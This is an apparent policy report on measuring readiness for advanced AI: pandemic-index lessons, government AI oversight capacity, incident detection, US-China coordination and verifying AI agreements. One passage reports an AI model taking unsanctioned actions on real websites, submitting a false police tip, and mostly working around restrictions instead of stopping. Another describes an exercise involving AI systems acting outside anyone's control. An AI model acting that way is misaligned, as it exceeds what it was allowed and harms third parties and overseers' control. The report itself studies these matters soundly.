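Preparedness scores may not predict performance partly because assessors can see whether a plan exists more easily than whether anyone will follow it. *Pandemic Preparedness*, a study of plans in the Americas, cites reviews from Ghana and Europe which found that pandemic plans did not match the countries' actual capacities. The United States had plenty of capacity in 2020 and used it badly. Ledesma and colleagues rank it 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted excess mortality, and they blame states that pursued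 different strategies, federal rules that delayed early testing, and mixed messages to the public. Questions about laboratories would not have revealed these problems. *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* likewise argues that preparedness measures miss political leadership, trust and the ability to adapt quickly.

An average also hides weak spots. GHS Index's *United States of America* (2021) gives the country 75.2 for its health system, above the world average of 31.5. But within that category, it gives 33.5 for access to healthcare, below the world average of 55.2.

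Another problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If assessors work from public documents, the easiest way to raise a score is to publish a plan. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, which rated how easy each country made it to run a company, became a target for India's government. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of the reforms were genuine, but the bank assessed India only on conditions in Delhi and Mumbai. The bank dropped the ranking in 2021, after outside investigators found that its staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior managers.

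The first edition of the Global Health Security Index came out too soon before COVID-19 for governments to have had much chance to game their scores. Later editions may predict performance less well because governments have had more time to do so.

### Exercises as a measure

An exercise can test whether officials use their plans in a simulated crisis. Two exercises held before 2020 suggested that the index's two top-ranked countries were less prepared than their scores indicated.

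In October 2016 British officials spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The government's report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for one, and listed 22 lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later heard that officials had completed work on only eight of them by June 2020, partly because the government had moved staff to plan for a no-deal Brexit. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation with 12 states in which an influenza virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. The draft report, dated October 2019, described confusion over which agency was in charge and states that struggled to get supplies. The index ranked the United States first that same month.

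Both exercises revealed weaknesses that mattered a few months or years later, but neither led to enough fixes in time. Both also assumed influenza, so they provided little evidence about whether a government could control a different virus through testing and contact tracing. Exercises are also limited as measures because each is a single trial of a scenario the organisers chose, the participants know that nobody will die, and two countries' exercises are rarely similar enough to compare.

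Scoring countries on whether they run exercises does not solve this problem. The Global Health Security Index has an indicator for whether a country practises its response plans, and *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* gives its weight as 13.7% of the response category. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant correlation between that indicator and mortality. An exercise helps only if someone acts on its findings, and the indicator does not record whether anyone does.

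Exercises on advanced AI are newer. In 2025 the research organisation RAND published lessons from a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior US security officials during a wave of cyberattacks. They had to respond before they knew whether a foreign government or AI systems outside anyone's control were responsible, and the right response depended heavily on the answer. This finding is more specific than a low score for "resilience" because it identifies an ability a government could build, which is tracing such an attack quickly. To turn the exercise into a measure, organisers could repeat it every year with a changed scenario, record how long participants take to identify the source, and publish how many of the previous year's recommendations the government has carried out.

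### What to carry over to AI

The Global Health Security Index published detailed scores before the COVID-19 pandemic, so that others could prove them wrong. Builders of an AI index should do the same, and they could go further by specifying in advance which events will count as tests and which outcomes will count as success. Otherwise, researchers can choose among outcomes and adjustments afterwards, as both sides of the COVID-19 dispute were free to do.

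Preparedness scores can be tested before a catastrophe. In an earlier study that used pre-pandemic data, Boyd and colleagues checked the index against ordinary infectious diseases and found that a score ten points higher was associated with a 4.8% lower share of deaths from them. Smaller AI incidents could be used to test AI preparedness scores in the same way. Health agencies already have a target called 7-1-7, which allows seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to start an effective response. A similar target for AI incidents would record how quickly institutions acted, which could be compared directly with the speed of the threat. A published emergency plan should earn few points until someone has used it in an incident or an unannounced drill.

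Accounting for income is especially important when comparing countries. The countries that matter most for transformative AI are mostly rich or technologically advanced, so their governments would learn little from an index that mainly separates rich countries from poor ones.

The undercounting that misled researchers in 2020 will recur with AI. A government that requires companies to report incidents and pays people to investigate them will record more incidents than one that does neither. Unless an index adjusts for how thoroughly each country looks for incidents, it will score the first government as less prepared.

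## State capacity to oversee AI

Requiring companies to report AI incidents and paying people to investigate them both take state capacity. A government can be good at one part of it, such as making decisions, but bad at learning what is happening or carrying its decisions out. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models far better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, within days the White House had set up a task force and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of banks, but weeks later the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos. Some of the people who had to carry out the government's decisions therefore could not study the threat.

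### The long record of general state capacity

Political scientists were measuring state capacity long before anyone worried about AI. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), define it as the ability to perform a modern state's core functions: protecting the country from external threats, keeping order, providing basic infrastructure and raising revenue. They treat that ability as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects many things people can observe. They collected 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, such as how often a country holds a census and how much of its tax revenue comes from income tax. They then modelled each indicator as

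indicator = *c* + *λ* × capacity + error

where *c* and *λ* differ between indicators but stay the same for every country and year. A statistical program looks for the capacity values that best account for all the indicators together. The result correlates strongly with the World Bank's rating of countries' statistical systems (0.83) and hardly at all with the number of police officers per thousand people (0.03).

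One test compared the measure with how well countries return undeliverable letters. Economists had sent ten such letters to each of 159 countries, and about 60% came back. Among countries with the same income, those that scored one point higher on the capacity scale (roughly one standard deviation) returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters, and returned them 69 days sooner. The measure therefore captures more than wealth, although its correlation with the logarithm of income per person is still 0.79.

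State capacity rose in most countries between 1975 and 2015. It rose most in Uganda, Bolivia and Rwanda. The countries where it fell most include Somalia, Libya and Venezuela. Our World in Data (2026) still shows 2015 as the last year of the series, seven years before ChatGPT's release.

The World Bank's scores for government effectiveness run from 1996 to 2024. They combine surveys and expert ratings of public services, the civil service and policymaking, and have a correlation of 0.91 with Hanson and Sigman's measure. Until recently, they could not show whether the world's governments were improving. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the old method set the world average to zero every year, so if every government had improved by the same amount, no country's score would have changed.

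The bank's 2025 revision lets the world average vary, keeps the scale and weight of each data source constant, and recalculates all scores back to 1996. It also adds a fixed scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is an imaginary country with the worst possible rating from every source that covers the whole world, and 100 is one with the best. The revision still sets the spread between countries to the same value every year, so the scores can't show whether governments are becoming more alike.

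On the new scale, average government effectiveness is in the low to mid 50s. It rose by a statistically significant amount until about 2016 and has fallen slightly since 2020. Across the bank's six measures of governance, only about 7% of economies scored clearly better in 2024 than in 2004, and about 6% scored clearly worse. The scores are based on perceptions, which recent events can influence, and the pandemic may explain some of the decline. Still, they show no sign that governments in general became more capable during the years when AI advanced fastest.

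A state's general capacity is only loosely related to its ability to oversee AI. Gandhi and colleagues suggest measuring general capacity by tax revenue, control of territory and the impartiality of public services, and treat it as background to a society's vulnerability. A government can do well on all three measures without employing anyone who can test an AI model. Hanson and Sigman distinguish what a state can do from what it chooses to do. The choice also matters for readiness, since a capable government that doesn't examine AI systems will know no more about them than an incapable one, although it could start examining them sooner.

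### Who in government understands the models

In 2023 the British and American governments each set up an institute to test advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute initially reported having over 30 technical staff. It now reports more than 100, along with £66 million a year in funding and access to leading models before their release. The institute was still hiring in August 2026, and its job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), calls it the largest and best-funded team of its kind.

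The American institute has fared worse. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is small by every standard proposed for it.

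| The US centre's yearly funding | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Congress's allocation for 2026 | 10 |
| The same, with that year's share of a federal loan | 15 |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre | 26 |
| The president's request for 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's estimate for doing everything the government has asked of it | 84 |
| The same share of government spending as Britain's institute | 850 |

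IFP campaigns for a larger centre, but politicians have reached similar conclusions. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who said the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, shows that in the year the centre received $10 million, its parent agency received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI.

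Hiring is difficult even with funding. Federal salaries top out at around $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes as a fraction of what even a median AI specialist earns in industry. IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000 for technical staff, or $350,000 with overheads. At $350,000 each, the centre's $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

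The centre has also struggled to keep its leaders. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and that White House officials have asked its staff to report to them informally. Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. Outsiders cannot check which is happening while the reports stay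 private. That autumn, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Governments can also learn from independent evaluators, if companies give them access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) objected that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select.

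Two AI companies gave some assessors much better access that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR now had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

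METR has less authority over Anthropic than bank examiners have over banks. Bank examiners work for a government agency that has a legal right to be on site and can order a bank to change its practices. METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited, and it has no power to order changes. Redactions can also remove a great deal, as they did from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research.

Even so, a resident evaluator can see things that a test of a finished model would miss, such as how a company handles a warning from its own staff. Two useful indicators of this access would be the number of companies with resident evaluators and the time between a finding and its publication, which would show whether requests for delay were common.

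### Powers to inspect or stop a model

A company can withdraw access that it granted voluntarily. The European Union has gone furthest towards making access a legal requirement. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) and test the models itself. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies that break the rules risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

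Britain's institute is a research organisation inside a government department and has no comparable role. It describes its access to models as part of its collaboration with AI companies. The United States has relied mostly on promises. Under President Biden, the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new institute. In September 2026, President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

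The US centre doesn't yet have a firm legal basis of its own. In June 2026 a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Passing the bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but the centre could still need a company's permission to test a model.

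The number of models the Commission has tested and changes it has required would be better evidence of capacity than its legal powers. Legal powers are easy to look up, but like the pandemic plans that earned countries high scores before COVID-19, they don't show how well a government will perform.

### From a new capability to a rule in force

The AI Act shows how long it can take to turn a concern into an enforceable rule. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released while Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and they added rules for general-purpose models before agreeing on it.

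| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on the text | 31 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
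| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Proposed new date for high-risk uses such as hiring | 79 |
| August 2028 | Proposed new date for AI in products such as medical devices | 87 |

The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Lawmakers took 12 of those months to agree on a text and another 8 to bring it into force. The remaining 24 months, more than half of the delay, were a transition period that they had written into the Act, so they could have shortened the delay without negotiating any faster. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

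They had reasons not to, since companies had to learn what the law required and the Commission had to hire people to enforce it. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, largely because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply weren't ready. The Act's original core would then take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed it.

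Capabilities can spread much faster. Even at the slowest rate that Roodman and Bye reported, 4.7-fold a year, the price of a given level of AI performance falls almost 300-fold in 44 months. A rule that takes as long as the EU's will usually arrive after a capability has spread far beyond the companies that first developed it. The rule can still govern those companies' later models if lawmakers wrote it broadly enough to cover abilities they hadn't seen.

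Governments can act faster by executive order than by legislation, but orders are easier to undo. In October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed an order that required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An indicator of how quickly governments make rules should therefore also record how long the rules last.

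### How long an incident can go unnoticed

Rules about incidents help only if somebody notices the incidents. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), along with other actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, and the tip went to spam, but the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

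Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". The 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks allows eight days for the same two steps. Anthropic took more than seven times as long, although the model had acted under the company's own supervision, where problems should be easiest to notice.

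This is a single, harmless case. The delay could be shorter after a serious incident if victims complained at once, or longer if the model concealed what it had done. The case became public because Anthropic searched its records and published what it found. A company that never searched would have no delay to report, even if similar incidents had occurred.

Legal deadlines do little to speed up detection because they usually start when a company discovers an incident. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. A company that discovers an incident after two months can report it a week later and meet the deadline. Regulators would learn more if every report had to give three dates: when the incident happened, when someone noticed it, and when the company told those affected. The median gap between the first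 two dates would directly measure detection time, but nobody publishes it yet for AI.

### Whether oversight is keeping pace

Governments have improved most at learning about AI, though unevenly. Before 2023, neither Britain nor the United States had an institute for testing advanced models. Britain's has grown steadily and has staff who can examine models before public release. The American centre lost leaders and stopped publishing in the same year that models became much more dangerous in cyberattacks, and most leading developers are American. Governments' power to carry out their decisions has grown mainly in Europe. The record since 2023 gives little reason to think that legislatures have become faster at making decisions.

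Britain is still building its capacity to oversee AI more slowly than AI is advancing. The technical staff of its institute has roughly tripled. Even if that took only one year, it would be less than the 4.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for the world's capacity to run AI agents. The president's 2027 request would raise the American centre's funding to 1.8 times its 2026 level if Congress grants it in full.

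Staff may not need to grow as fast as the number of agents, because one team can test a model that millions of people will use. IFP argues that evaluators can do much of their work up front, since a good set of tests can last for many years. That looks optimistic. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided doubled between March and October 2026, so tests that separate safe models from dangerous ones in one year may be too easy in the next. Running the tests is also laborious, since IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was flawed.

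AI can do some of the reading involved in overseeing AI, so a government institute's output could grow faster than its payroll. Its staff would then have to check whether the AI had read accurately, and their oversight would depend partly on AI made by the companies they oversee. As this happens, headcount and budgets will become worse indicators of the institute's capacity. The time between a company finishing a model and a government evaluator finishing examining it would still be a meaningful indicator.

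## International coordination on AI and other shared risks

A government that oversees its own AI companies well is still affected by models developed in other countries. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot stop anyone from training one in California or Hangzhou. Governments have to coordinate to address this, and the obvious way to track their progress is to count their agreements.

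The number of international treaties is a poor indicator of coordination. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) puts that number at more than 250,000, but a count gives a ban on a class of weapons the same weight as a deal on landing rights, and it includes treaties that their members ignore. Counting the results of a summit has the same flaw. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which covers Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that September, lists a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents as the seventh result and the lease of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta as the eighth.

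### A ladder of stronger evidence

A more useful test is what an agreement obliges governments to do and how easily others can tell whether they are doing it. The table orders agreements by these two standards, from weakest to strongest evidence of coordination.

| Rung | What governments do | Sign that it works | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Meet and exchange views | Meetings continue when relations are bad | US-Soviet arms talks |
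| Joint statement | Publish the same commitment | Both governments' texts match | Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war |
| Incident channel | Appoint people to send and answer warnings | Quick answers in drills and real incidents | The Washington-Moscow hotline |
| Common standards | Define and test for dangers in the same way | Two countries' tests give the same result | Shared rules for investigating air accidents |
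| Binding limits | Accept a legal ceiling on what they may do | Members give up something they wanted | The Biological Weapons Convention |
| Verified compliance | Let others check | Inspectors get in, and cheating comes to light | New START until 2020 |

An incident channel is stronger evidence of readiness than a joint statement because governments have to staff it and can test it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline the following year, and operators have tested it every hour since. But the existence of a channel is weak evidence until somebody uses it under strain. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but the Chinese minister declined the American secretary's call in February 2023,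 after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

Governments sometimes agree to ban something without setting up a way to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it was a member.

### Whether treaties work

Hoffman's team spent ten years looking for evidence that treaties achieve their goals. One member recounts for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. They pooled the results of the 82 better-quality studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not.

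Enforcement was the only feature negotiators can choose that showed potential to improve those weaker fields. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore advise policymakers to include enforcement mechanisms in future treaties. The protocol for an earlier review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with legal penalties and fines.

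*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that countries in a trade agreement exchange concessions, so each has something to lose and a reason to complain when another breaks the rules. Other fields lack this advantage. When a government mistreats its own citizens, its neighbours lose nothing, so they have much less reason to act. In disarmament, every country cares whether each of the others has kept its promise, because a single cheat can endanger them all, so disarmament treaties rely on independent inspection.

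Limits on dangerous AI would be like disarmament agreements, because one country that secretly ignored them could put everyone at risk. Countries could enforce these limits the way they enforce trade agreements, for example by making access to advanced chips depend on compliance.

Some accounts overstate the synthesis. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental treaties, describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but the synthesis covers only treaties whose effects had been measured. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably caused a rise in child labour. That is hard to establish, because governments choose which treaties to join and may record a problem more carefully after joining. The COVID-19 comparisons went wrong for a similar reason. Security treaties are especially hard to judge by comparing members with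 non-members, because wars between nuclear powers have been too rare.

Enforcement may also appear more effective than it is. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than what the governments would have done anyway. Governments may likewise accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. High compliance can therefore mean that a treaty required little, so an index of coordination should record what members gave up as well as whether they complied.

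Hoffman and colleagues found that when treaties worked, they worked more through socialization, meaning that governments took on shared norms, than through slow legal processes. This favours the lower rungs, since talks and declarations can contribute to socialization, although most of the treaties in the synthesis involved plenty of both and still failed.

### Ozone and nuclear weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of an environmental treaty that succeeded. It has phased out 98% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, according to *Lessons for COP30*, and every member of the United Nations has joined. It had the kind of enforcement that the synthesis favours. Members agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Members can also tighten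 the schedule for chemicals already on the list without ratifying a new treaty each time, which matters when the science is changing.

Atmospheric measurements also made cheating detectable. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant and foaming agent, had been rising for about six years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Detection was slow, but it didn't require factory inspections.

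Nuclear arms control, by contrast, has weakened. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades.

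President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump called instead for experts to work on a new and better treaty. The two militaries agreed to resume high-level talks, and the following week Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Over six years, talks and a conditional promise that either side could end at any time had replaced verified compliance.

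AI resembles the ozone case in that a few companies make the key product, and the warhead case in that a country might gain a decisive advantage by cheating on an agreement. But refrigerant makers had substitutes within reach, and frontier AI has none. A training run also leaves no trace in the air for others to measure, so any check would depend on technical means built for the purpose.

Pandemic agreements show that governments can add a treaty without making much progress on coordination. Member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* points out that most existing tools for monitoring preparedness are voluntary or rely on countries' self-reports. It calls for adding independent review because critics regularly question the reliability of those reports.

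### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments began meeting at this level about advanced AI in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration stating that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, but the meeting led to a regular scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report*.

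At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. They agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. One of the 16, Zhipu, was Chinese. The promises were voluntary, there was no penalty for breaking them, and each company set its own threshold.

Later that year, ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, launched a network of government AI safety institutes. It has run joint tests of models to find out why teams get different results. The network is the closest governments have come to common standards, but China is not a member.

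The summits then grew larger and less focused on danger. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement in February 2025, including China but not the United States or Britain. A year later in New Delhi, about 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration, including all three. The number of signatories tripled between 2023 and 2026, but the additional ones took on very little, because the New Delhi text relies on voluntary initiatives and is mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

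In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a more permanent arrangement, consisting of a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first two meetings are set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may not prescribe policy, and both bodies deal only with civilian uses of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

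The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union have signed it. The treaty excludes national defence and gives each country wide discretion over how to apply its principles to private companies, so it does not limit what a frontier developer may build. Although binding, it does less about the most dangerous models than a working channel for reporting incidents might.

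### The United States and China in 2026

Coordination between the United States and China matters most because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they held no second round before the Biden administration ended. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment.

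Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their first meeting, in Beijing in May, helped make the two countries' treatment of AI more pragmatic, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an AI alert system. They did not discuss American export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). It was the first AI dialogue within those consultations, but the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

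Both governments published the results of Xi's subsequent state visit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's list both include plans for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. China's list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

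Neither text defines an incident. Stan (2026) notes that gap in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* and quotes Michael Kratsios's warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments could settle those details privately, but outsiders have no evidence that they have.

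Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said in prepared remarks on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. Exchanging test methods would be a first step towards common standards.

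The written record from Shenzhen is less detailed than the one from September. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it reports no reply from Trump on the subject. It doesn't mention an exchange of test methods or a start date for the incident channel. The only agreement it describes between the two sides is an action plan for their relationship in general.

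Other claims come from officials and the press. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's article on the talks does not mention that agreement. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

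If Bessent's account is right, the agreement covers far more than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it is weaker evidence of coordination, because both governments published the 2024 commitment and either could cite it to the other. The word "involved" is also vaguer than "control", since it would cover a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds.

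### Which way coordination is moving

| Step on AI | Who took part | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joint statement |
| Seoul company promises, 2024 | 16 companies | Joint statement, with thresholds each company sets |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Ten members, without China | Early work on common standards |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Mostly Western countries | Binding, but with no limit on frontier models |
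| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | About 90 signatories | Joint statement |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025–26 | UN members, over US opposition | Talks |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments, in writing | Talks |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments, in writing | Agreed, with no public sign that it operates |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | One American official's account | Talks |

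Nothing in the table both limits what a developer may build and lets another country check compliance. Coordination on AI has improved only slightly since Bletchley. The United States and China took 34 months to go from signing the same declaration to agreeing on an incident channel. Even at the slowest rate Roodman and Bye measured, the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 80-fold in that time. Coordination on AI has therefore almost certainly fallen behind the demands on it. Coordination on nuclear arms has declined in absolute terms as well.

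Pessimists blame rivalry between the United States and China. BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved. If treaties work best when members have something to trade, keeping chips out of the AI talks removed the most obvious thing to bargain with. In September, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi was urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, and both leaders repeated those public positions in November. China gives up little by taking Xi's position while American companies are ahead, because any shared limit would bind those companies first.

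Optimists think that visible danger has begun to overcome this. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the September agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. There is some historical precedent, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that the two governments should get into the habit of talking before they need to.

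The evidence fits both views because they concern different levels of cooperation. Fear of an accident gives rivals a reason to warn each other, and neither side has to give up any capability to do so. Binding limits would require both to give up some, and nothing either government put in writing in 2026 suggests that it is willing to. Proposals for an agreed slowdown depend on such limits and on a way to verify them.

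The incident channel is the best place to look for a change. If the two governments published a shared definition of an incident and the response times from regular drills, outsiders could compare those times with the two months Anthropic took to detect and report one false tip. If one government sent an alert during a dispute over Taiwan or chips and the other answered within hours, that would be stronger evidence than another 90 signatures.

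## Technology for verifying AI agreements

An incident channel can work without verification, but governments are unlikely to accept binding limits on AI unless they can detect cheating. Better verification would therefore widen the range of limits they could agree to.

### What inspectors would have to find out

Most proposals focus on chips. Anyone can copy code and data, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a handful of companies can make them. Inspectors would need to know who holds large numbers of these chips, where the chips are, and what they are being used for.

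*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the training run its developer described, test whether the model meets the agreed rules, account for all the computing done in known data centres, and make sure there are no hidden data centres. Anyone cheating will exploit the task that inspectors do worst, so a readiness score for verification should use the lowest of the four tasks' scores.

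### How far along each layer is

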